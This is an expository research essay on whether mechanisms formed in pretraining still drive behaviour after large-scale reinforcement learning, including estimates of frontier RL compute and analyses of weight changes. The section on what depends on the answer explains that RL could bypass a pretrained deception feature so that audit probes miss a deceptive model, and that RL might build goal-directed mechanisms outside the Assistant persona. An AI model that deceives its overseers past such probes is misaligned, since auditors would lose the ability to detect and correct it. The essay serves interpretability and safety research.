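# What evidence could show whether pretrained mechanisms survive reinforcement learning at frontier scale

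## What does it mean for a pretrained mechanism to persist?

Large language models acquire their abilities in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large text corpus. Later stages adjust the same network so that it follows instructions and solves problems. In one of these, reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own answers and is adjusted to make the successful ones more likely. After RL, small open models still seem to rely mostly on mechanisms formed in pretraining. We don't know whether this stays true when RL uses as much computing power as pretraining, so we also don't know how far findings about the internals of current models will apply to stronger ones.

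### How training proceeds

To predict text well, a network must learn to carry out some procedures as well as remember phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, which requires the multiplication algorithm to continue correctly. The network at the end of pretraining is called the base model. Its training corpus contains both correct and incorrect arithmetic, so a base model that can multiply correctly will not always do so.

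Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model by having it imitate example responses. When another model wrote the examples, SFT is a form of distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples. A reward scores each attempt, and an update to the network's weights makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the attempts by checking a final answer or running a test suite. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL algorithm, compares each attempt with the group's average, so the two successes become more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight fail, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. RL can therefore only strengthen behaviors the model already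 shows some of the time, although those behaviors change during training.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the same network before, during and after RL.

### A model that goes back and corrects itself

A model computing 347 × 28 might write that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,676, and add the two. If it then writes "Wait", returns to the second product, changes it to 2,776 and gets 9,716, it has backtracked. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes a solution as a path through states s₀, …, sₙ and backtracking as a jump from some sᵢ to an earlier sⱼ, from which the model tries a different step. Noticing an error is separate from backtracking, since a model can notice a mistake and carry on. Backtracking became well known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and *Select and Improve*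 (2026) cites it as a prominent case of RL amplifying a strategy.

The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In practice, the structure is usually a direction. If *h* is the list of activations and φ is a feature's direction, φ·*h* measures how strongly the feature is active. Adding a multiple of φ to *h* strengthens the feature, which researchers call steering. Removing φ from *h* is one form of ablation.

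A mechanism is an internal computation that causes a behavior. It consists of features and the connections that use them. Researchers often draw a mechanism as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features or network components and whose edges carry information between them. The mechanism for backtracking, for example, might consist of a feature that represents doubt about the last step and a connection from that feature to whatever makes the model write "Wait".

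That picture is a guess, but parts of it have experimental support. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They collected 300 of its solutions, had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked, and averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each of those places. They then subtracted the overall average activation to get a direction. They computed a second direction the same way, using the base model's activations as it read the same solutions. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of roughly 42 degrees, which is close because random directions in this space are usually about 90 degrees apart.

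Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model increased backtracking about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model produced no backtracking. So the base model already had the feature, or something near it, and fine-tuning gave it a new use. However, this is one model, trained with SFT rather than RL, and Ward and colleagues found that the direction and backtracking can each occur without the other. They present the result as an existence proof for one component of a mechanism that is otherwise unknown.

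Ward and colleagues also suspect that their direction represents something more abstract than backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) points to confidence as a candidate. A direction that controls a model's stated confidence also changes the probability that it backtracks, about as much as a direction extracted from backtracking examples does. Steering along the confidence direction from the middle of a solution changed the number of answers the model proposed by between −4.18 and +4.75, with little loss of accuracy. This may not be the direction Ward and colleagues found, but the result makes it more plausible that theirs represents doubt.

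### Four claims that go by the name of persistence

Someone who says that pretrained mechanisms survive later training could mean any of these:

1. Presence: the old features still exist in the network.
2. Wiring: the old connections between them are intact.
3. Causation: the old mechanisms still produce the behavior.
4. No additions: nothing important has grown up beside them.

In the Llama experiment, presence holds to a good approximation but wiring does not, because the same direction leads to "Wait" in one network and not in the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, found a similar split in circuits. They also used supervised training, fine-tuning older open models on arithmetic tasks the models had done badly, and mapped the responsible circuits at successive checkpoints. Edges changed at two to three times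 the rate of nodes. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, since a node can stay in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, which makes nodes look steadier almost by construction.

A pretrained mechanism can also remain in the model without causing its behavior. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The capability for toxic output was "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention restored it. Their account of how the bypass works now looks incomplete, because *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested four models and found that damping a few toxic neurons explains only part of the effect. The distinction between absent and bypassed mechanisms doesn't depend on that account.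 An earlier study of synthetic tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), had described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over pretrained capabilities, and a few steps of further training could remove that wrapper.

In the backtracking example, a bypass would mean that after a long RL run, the doubt feature still rises when the model writes 2,676, but the model backtracks because it has learned to go back after every subtotal, right or wrong. The doubt feature would look intact, but ablating it would not change how often the model backtracks. Evidence from three 32-billion-parameter models in the confidence study makes this scenario more plausible. About 87% of their solutions contained a single distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average, so much of their backtracking corrected nothing. However,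 the same study's steering result suggests that confidence still has a causal effect on backtracking.

A feature can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient to produce it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of arithmetic-reasoning features in RL experiments on small Qwen models. Ablating these features after RL substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics, while ablating matched control features had almost no effect. But injecting the same features into the model as it was before RL recovered only a small fraction of the accuracy gained through RL. Du and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on a computation the network has to sustain as it generates text, which adding a fixed vector to its activations cannot supply.

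The claim that training added no new mechanisms is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out mechanisms that no one has found. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits before and after distillation and found that about two-thirds of the original attention heads (components that move information between tokens) remained active, alongside a substantial number of newly active heads. The new heads "extend, rather than replace" the old machinery, so the original mechanisms are still present but are not the only ones. It is less clear whether the new heads are important. Switching off a handful of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter model *raised* the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Under GRPO, the paper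 found fewer new heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward changed.

We cannot distinguish any of these cases by behavior alone. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that implement an algorithm change during training while the algorithm stays the same, and other work in which components take on a new function. A model can keep backtracking with the same success rate even if its internals become quite different.

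From here on, mechanism persistence without further qualification means the causal claim, that mechanisms built in pretraining still produce the behavior.

### Three hypotheses about more RL

Let ρ be the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute for a given model. What happens to mechanism persistence as ρ increases?

*Reuse* means that RL keeps drawing on pretrained mechanisms however much it is scaled up. The simplest argument for this is the one about the eight attempts. RL reinforces outputs the model already produces, and its existing mechanisms produce them. Marks and colleagues add that deep learning probably has a bias towards adapting existing structure, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. Their own theory relies on reuse, and they report, as an impression rather than a measurement, that its predictions did not seem to get worse during 2025, when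 post-training grew a great deal.

*Gradual takeover.* New mechanisms account for a growing share of behavior as ρ rises. RL can build mechanisms from nothing, since randomly initialized networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL alone. Those networks had no pretrained mechanisms to reuse, so they don't show what RL will do when there are plenty. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. It pretrains a small network on chains of elementary symbol rewrites, then rewards only correct final answers. After RL, the network solved held-out problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more samples. On a circuit-simplification task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after RL found short solutions within 16 samples that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

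How much this supports takeover depends on what one counts as new. The learned shortcuts compress elementary steps into larger reusable ones, so the network may have combined old features in a new way. The strategy also appeared before RL, though rarely in 1,024 samples, so RL had something to amplify, at least in principle. Still, the early part of a takeover should look from outside like a strategy going from almost unseen to routine. Marks and colleagues are sympathetic to reuse, but they expect massively larger post-training to make models less similar to their base. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a reader called the effect of continued RL scaling an especially important question and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such training starts to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes that of pretraining.

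In the *threshold* case, replacement is slight below some value of ρ and fast above it. This is supported by analogy with grokking, the best-studied case of abrupt change during training, which Barez and colleagues review. A network learns to do modular arithmetic on its training examples early, performs near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply on them. One explanation is that a circuit that memorizes competes with one that generalizes. An RL-built mechanism might likewise have little effect until it outcompetes the pretrained one, then quickly replace it.

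But in grokking, the generalizing circuit grows gradually during the long plateau and only the behavior jumps, so a steady takeover inside a model could look like a threshold from the outside. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining, and RL on a pretrained model is even further from the grokking experiments.

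To compare the hypotheses one needs a number, and a natural choice is the recovery fraction, the share of RL's gain that mechanisms found in the base model can reproduce:

recovery fraction = (A_rebuilt − A_base) / (A_RL − A_base)

Here A is accuracy on a set of problems, and "rebuilt" refers to the base model with its own mechanisms switched on at the right moments. If the base model solves 40% of the problems, the RL model 80% and the rebuilt model 70%, the recovery fraction is 0.75. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) reached about that level on average for four small to mid-sized RL-trained models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The predictions for behavior use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

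| As ρ rises | Features | Causal tests | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Base-model features remain and few important new ones appear | Recovery fraction stays level; ablating base-model mechanisms keeps disabling the behavior | Most problems the RL model solves are ones the base model solves at large k |
| Gradual takeover | Features with no counterpart in the base model make up a steadily growing share | Recovery fraction declines steadily; the same ablations do less and less damage | A growing share of solved problems is out of the base model's reach at any practical k |
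| Threshold | Little change, then many new features within a narrow range of ρ | Recovery fraction stays level, then drops steeply; ablations lose their effect over the same range | Perhaps a jump, though not necessarily at the same ρ |

At low ρ, the predictions in the three rows are nearly the same. In a model that received little RL, reuse would produce a high recovery fraction, but so would the early stage of a takeover or the flat part before a threshold.

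A fall in the recovery fraction is also ambiguous. Venhoff and colleagues recovered far less of the gain in distilled models, but they say their steering method may partly explain this. To demonstrate convincingly that a new mechanism has taken over, researchers would need to identify it and show by ablation that the behavior depends on it.

### What rests on the answer

Several safety methods depend on persistence, though not all on the same kind. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. Marks and colleagues mention that Anthropic's pre-release audits include monitoring probes for a chosen set of traits, such as deception and awareness of being evaluated. They expect such audits to stay workable partly because a deceptive assistant should represent deception much as the network represents deceptive people in pretraining text. A probe built on that expectation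 gives a reading only if the pretrained feature is still present, and the reading helps explain why the model acts only if the feature still influences its behavior. If RL bypassed the old deception feature, the probe would not detect the model's deception, and the auditors would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

The persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues, holds that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To conclude from this that the Assistant's traits account for everything the system does, we would also need to know that RL added almost no new mechanisms, because a goal-directed mechanism that RL built separately could act outside the character. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is.

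They also name a bias that affects most of the evidence in this area. Interpretability tools may work better on representations inherited from pretraining than on ones that RL created, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse. Researchers can also underestimate it. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that represents activations using a few features from a large set) loses accuracy when moved from one checkpoint to another, because the directions drift. A probe may therefore stop working after RL even though the mechanism it detected persists.

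### The standard for settling it

Settling the question here requires a result that one hypothesis predicts and the others make unlikely, with the prediction fixed before the measurement. By Bayes' rule, evidence E favors reuse over takeover by the ratio P(E | reuse) / P(E | takeover). If both hypotheses predict E, the ratio is close to 1, however careful the measurement. A high recovery fraction in another lightly trained model is therefore weak evidence, because both hypotheses predict it. The same recovery fraction at ρ = 1 would be much stronger evidence for reuse, provided that advocates of takeover had predicted a lower one beforehand.

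A fair test of persistence names the features and interventions before the RL run, so that researchers can't later pick whichever base-model features happened to survive. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behavior are retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then go back over the saved checkpoints. A fair test also states in advance how large a change will count. That requires a rerun band, the range of differences between repeated runs of one recipe that differ only in random seed. If reruns alone move the recovery fraction between 0.70 and 0.78, a drop from 0.76 to 0.71 could be due to the seed.

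The threshold hypothesis is hard to test under this standard because, in its basic form, it doesn't specify the value of ρ at which the break should occur. If the curve is level up to some ratio, the threshold could still lie above it. The hypothesis becomes testable when its proponents specify where the break should occur or which measurable precursor should appear first. Otherwise, a level curve supports reuse only up to the highest ratio measured.

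## How much reinforcement learning do frontier models receive?

To test whether pretrained mechanisms survive RL at frontier scale, researchers need to know the ratio ρ of RL compute to pretraining compute that frontier models have reached. For DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented early reasoning model, ρ was about 0.2. Two companies have since claimed values near or above 1, but their statements leave the unit unclear or mix RL with other kinds of training. OpenAI and Anthropic released new data on their models in late 2026, mostly about pretraining.

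### The first reasoning models

Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and used about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI describes the estimate as quite uncertain.

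Other reasoning models of that period received far less RL. Nvidia reported 140,000 processor-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 10²³ operations, under 1% of the original base model's pretraining compute. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. Both models did well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to R1's. But both had gone through SFT on solutions from other reasoning models before RL, so we can infer little about ρ from a high score.

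OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The company published a graph on which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks the graph shows only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 plotted scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be very surprising if the graph showed total training compute.

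We need a starting point to get ρ from a factor of ten. In a later article, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI guessed that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, assuming OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. If o3 has a similar base, ten times as much RL would put it below ρ = 1, possibly far below.

Epoch AI also forecast that RL compute could catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year (about 1.6-fold every four months), then ρ, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, grows about 6.3-fold every four months. A model line that starts at ρ = 0.1 would reach parity in five months, and one that starts at 0.01 would take ten. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute.

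The forecast depended on developers finding enough suitable problems to train on, and Epoch AI thought they might not. Epoch AI also noted that developers may use a lot of compute on experiments to find out which problems and rewards work, and that the count for the final run doesn't include this compute.

### Claims of parity

In July 2025, xAI made what seems to be the first public claim of parity between RL and pretraining. *Grok 4* (2025), its launch announcement, describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. According to xAI, the run used over ten times more compute than earlier ones, and performance rose smoothly throughout. The claim is first-hand but also marketing, and "scale" could refer to operations or to time on the cluster, which can differ several-fold.

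Digital Applied, a marketing site, reports that Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, scaled RL twenty times further for its model Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. It also reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If the report is accurate, ρ may have passed 1 in a commercial model by early 2026. But post-training can include SFT and other stages as well as RL, so the report sets a lower bound only on their combined compute.

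It is harder to work out how much RL Cursor's next models received, because Cursor also continued their pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, trained it further on a data mix heavy in code, and then applied RL. Cursor had good reason to spend compute on the middle stage, since it found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. Aman Sanger of Cursor described the process as continued pretraining and high-compute RL, "a 4x scale-up", but it is unclear whether the factor of four covers both stages.

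Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's "own post-training and RL stack". One might conclude that ρ = 85/15, or about 5.7. However, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes continued pretraining for this model too, and the 85% may include it. If continued pretraining took *c* percent of the total, then

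ρ = (85 − c) / (15 + c)

ρ is 3 when *c* = 10, 1 when *c* = 35, and 1/3 when *c* = 60. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't estimate *c* from the size of the dataset. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that Cursor did a lot of its own training, but much weaker evidence that most of that training was RL.

Cursor's account eases the worry that suitable problems would run out. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Cursor also made and selected harder tasks during the run, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones.

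### What the laboratories disclosed in late 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports the company's pretraining losses, which measure how badly a base model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

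The losses still help indicate which models share a similar base. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on Kaplan's essay, lists losses of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. This makes it more likely that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, as Epoch AI had assumed. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149, so most of the improvement probably came after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from different evaluation settings.

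A model can improve a lot with relatively little RL compute. Epoch AI notes that R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without supervised fine-tuning, went from 10% to 71% on AIME in 8,000 RL steps, using a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining.

Kaplan also writes in the essay that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes RL. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

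This puts an upper bound on RL compute for the models it covers, but it doesn't determine ρ. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations could be equal parts pretraining and RL, or seven parts pretraining to one part RL. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed that laboratories report how they allocate compute. To help show whether pretrained mechanisms persist, such reports would need to give the split for individual models, since a company-wide share mixes final runs with experiments.

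Policy could also raise ρ. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan objects that laboratories would respond by applying very intense RL to smaller, cheaper base models. They might also move next-token prediction into the RL stage, and ρ would then no longer separate the two kinds of training.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Basis | Reliability |
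|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Below 0.0001 | Epoch AI, from published step and sample counts | Good |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Below 0.01 | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's processor-hours | Fairly good |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 0.2 | Epoch AI's estimate | Moderate |
| o1 (2024) | Probably below 0.1 | Epoch AI's guess | Low |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 1, unit unclear | xAI's announcement | Moderate for a very large run, low for the ratio |
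| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Above 1 for all post-training | Digital Applied, second-hand | Low to moderate |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Above 1 if continued pretraining took under 35% of the total | Handy AI, second-hand | Low |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Unknown; total below 10²⁶ operations | Kaplan | Good for the total |

On this evidence, "frontier RL scale" should mean a ρ of roughly 0.2 to a few. Parity is a sensible target for experiments because at least one company has probably come close to it and growth rates in 2025 pointed towards it.

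### The same run in five units

How large a parity run looks depends on what one counts. Take a model with 30 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and 15 trillion pretraining tokens. Running the network forward takes about 2 operations per parameter and token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about 4 more. Pretraining therefore costs

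6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

In RL, the model first has to write a rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task, and then trains on it. Writing adds a forward pass, which brings the cost to about 8 operations per parameter and token. To match pretraining, RL needs

2.7 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 11 trillion rollout tokens

At 30,000 tokens per rollout, the example's RL stage comes to 375 million rollouts. As a check, the same rule applied to R1, with about 37 billion active parameters and 2 trillion RL tokens, gives 6 × 10²³ operations, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. The two stages of the example together use 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eighteenth of 10²⁶, so Anthropic's limit is compatible with parity between pretraining and RL compute.

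| Unit | Pretraining | RL at equal operations | RL ÷ pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Processor time (relative) | 1 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 0.75 |
| Weight updates | 1 million | 92,000 | 0.09 |
| Feedback, at one bit per pretraining token | 15 trillion bits | At most 375 million bits | 1/40,000 |

RL takes more processor time than its operation count suggests because a model writes tokens one after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle, whereas pretraining processes long stretches of text in parallel. Companies commonly charge about five times as much for a token that a model writes as for one it reads. If that ratio reflects the real difference in efficiency, the 2 operations for writing would take as long as 10 in pretraining. Adding the 6 for training gives 16 instead of 8, so the RL run would occupy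 the cluster for twice as long as the same number of pretraining operations.

For Grok 4, if xAI meant that RL took as much GPU time as pretraining, the same assumptions give ρ = 0.5 in operations. If the whole RL stage instead ran at a fifth of pretraining's efficiency, ρ would be 0.2, no higher than R1's. Estimates that start from processor-hours have the same problem. To convert Nvidia's 140,000 hours to operations, Epoch AI had to assume that the processors ran at 30% of their peak rate, and it warned that the rate in RL could differ.

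A count of operations also includes computation that doesn't change the weights. Generating a group of rollouts takes compute even if they all get the same score, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. If the developer discards half of all rollouts before the training step, each token used for training takes 10 operations per parameter instead of 8. The count also depends on which computation is considered part of the run. Epoch AI mentions synthetic data and reward models (models trained to score answers), whose compute the usual sum of pretraining and post-training can leave out.

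The number of weight updates depends on batch size. The table assumes that pretraining makes one update per 15 million tokens and RL makes one per 4,096 rollouts. These values are plausible but don't come from a real run. Developers can also update the weights several times on the same batch of rollouts, which would increase the number of RL updates and take some extra compute.

Information is where RL and pretraining differ most. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If the chance of success is *p*, the average information is

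H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.81 bits of information on average if the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, and 0.08 bits if it solves it 1% of the time. All 375 million rewards in the example would fit into 47 megabytes. Pretraining provides feedback at every token. Even if each token supplied only one bit that the model could not predict, pretraining would provide 40,000 times as much information as reinforcement learning for the same number of operations.

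### How much can so little feedback change?

On this basis, one can argue that models learn very little from RL per unit of compute, so even a parity run would leave most of the pretrained network unchanged. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, supports the premise with benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models. A model can improve through more RL or by using more inference compute to think longer about each question. Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. He concludes that RL could grow so quickly only because it started from a very low base, and that further increases of this kind will soon be impractical.

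If Ord is right, developers may have little reason to push ρ far beyond 1, so the regime where a takeover is most likely would be rarer. But his measurements concern performance, which can stay almost level while a model's internals change.

The number of reward bits doesn't bound how far the weights move either. In a basic form of RL, the update from one rollout is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(rollout)

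where π(rollout) is the probability that the model assigns to its own attempt, ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest, and *A* says how much better the attempt scored than the average. The reward enters only through *A*, a single number. The direction has a component for every weight, and it comes from the network and the rollout. A reward of one bit can thus shift billions of weights, and many such shifts in a consistent direction add up.

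The amount of information and the size of the update are partly related, since the advantage *A* is zero when all scores in a group are equal. But standard GRPO divides the scores by their spread within the group, so a group with one success in eight attempts can produce about as large an update as a group with four.

The chess and Go networks show that sparse feedback can produce large changes, since the result of each game (a win, a loss or a draw) carried less than two bits. Some of these networks also trained on the results of their own search through possible moves, which used computation to produce much denser feedback without any more information from outside. The number of reward bits limits what a network can learn about the world from its rewards, but not how much structure it can build from what it already has.

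The information argument still gives some support to reuse. Picking one of a thousand strategies that a base model already has takes only about 10 bits, while specifying a complicated new one would take far more. We should therefore expect RL to select existing strategies early on, when the model has useful ones to select from. It's less clear what happens once RL has exhausted them.

Developers are also making the feedback denser. Cursor describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which a single reward at the end barely reflects one bad step. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's token probabilities with the hint in context. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. A 200-token message supplies 200 targets, each a distribution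 over the whole vocabulary, while the ordinary reward supplies a fraction of a bit for the entire rollout. The only new outside information is in the hint, but that is still a lot more than pass or fail. Distillation from specialist models also gives feedback at every token, so one bit per rollout is far too low an estimate for runs that use these methods.

### Which unit tracks pressure on old mechanisms?

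A pretrained mechanism changes only when updates change the weights that implement it. Weight updates are therefore the best of the five units for this purpose, provided their size is also considered. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the sum of the learning rates over a run gives an approximate upper limit on how far any weight can move.

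If the learning rate in the example averages 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 10⁻⁶ in RL, a million pretraining updates could move a weight by up to 100, and 92,000 RL updates could move it by up to 0.09. The possible movement would be about a thousand times larger in pretraining, even though both stages use the same number of operations. Real runs will differ, and a higher learning rate or smaller batches in RL would narrow the gap. But the calculation suggests that when ρ = 1, RL may have put much less pressure on a model's old mechanisms than the ratio implies.

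The weights may move less than this ceiling, because updates in opposite directions cancel. Anyone with the checkpoints can measure the net change. But the size of that change can mislead in both directions, because a small change to a few important connections may disable a mechanism, while a large change elsewhere may leave it intact. We need other methods to find out which mechanisms RL disrupted.

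Outsiders will rarely get learning rates or checkpoints for closed models, so operation counts are the best available substitute. Companies plan and sometimes report these counts, which depend less on hardware than GPU time does. From here on, ρ counts operations. An experiment that claims to reproduce a frontier value of ρ should also report the number of updates, the learning rates and the net change in the model's weights, since two runs with the same ρ can differ in all three.

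## How can one tell that RL changed a mechanism?

Researchers who have a model's weights from before and after RL can compare the weights, compare the features in the activations, or intervene on the activations and see how the behavior changes. Comparing weights is easiest but gives the weakest evidence about mechanisms. Comparing features can identify possible new mechanisms, but only an intervention tests whether a mechanism causes a behavior. With any of these methods, they also need to know how much two runs of the same training differ, which most studies have not measured.

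### Which weights changed?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵, and defined

update sparsity = 1 − (changed weights / all weights)

RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. After 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of R1-Zero's weights were still the same as its base model's.

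RL seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged mainly because it trains the model on text it was already likely to write. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on its own correct answers, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. In models that went through DPO on unfamiliar text, only about 7% did.

Rounding also causes some of the sparsity. Language models usually compute with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that an update to a weight *w* is lost in rounding unless it exceeds roughly |*w*|/256. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where smaller updates accumulate until they change the rounded value. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 8 × 10⁻⁵.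 At a typical RL learning rate, one step of the Adam optimizer moves a weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the rounded value changes only after around 26 steps in the same direction. In their experiments, about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same.

The count also depends on what one treats as a change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the numbers. For weights below about 0.002, the smallest possible change is less than 10⁻⁵, so a fixed tolerance of that size misses it. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on mathematics, kept 77% of its starting weights. By the stricter rule of Zhu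 and colleagues, it kept 54%. Two versions of a similar model that went through much longer RL kept 36% and 38%.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They cite another group's finding that it also mostly disappears with 32-bit storage. But rounding can't explain why separate RL runs tend to change the same weights. Across five runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, about 58% of the weights in a typical matrix that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained network's structure, which steers RL away from the directions in which its matrices act most strongly. This is some evidence that RL preserves the large-scale structure of the weights.

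An RL update that changes few weights could still change the pretrained mechanisms. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed nearly all of the network's matrices, and that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes what a matrix does. A sparse update can easily have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes 0.02% of the entries but affects every direction. However, rank counts a direction no matter how weak the effect, so a nearly full-rank update may still have most of its effect in a few directions.

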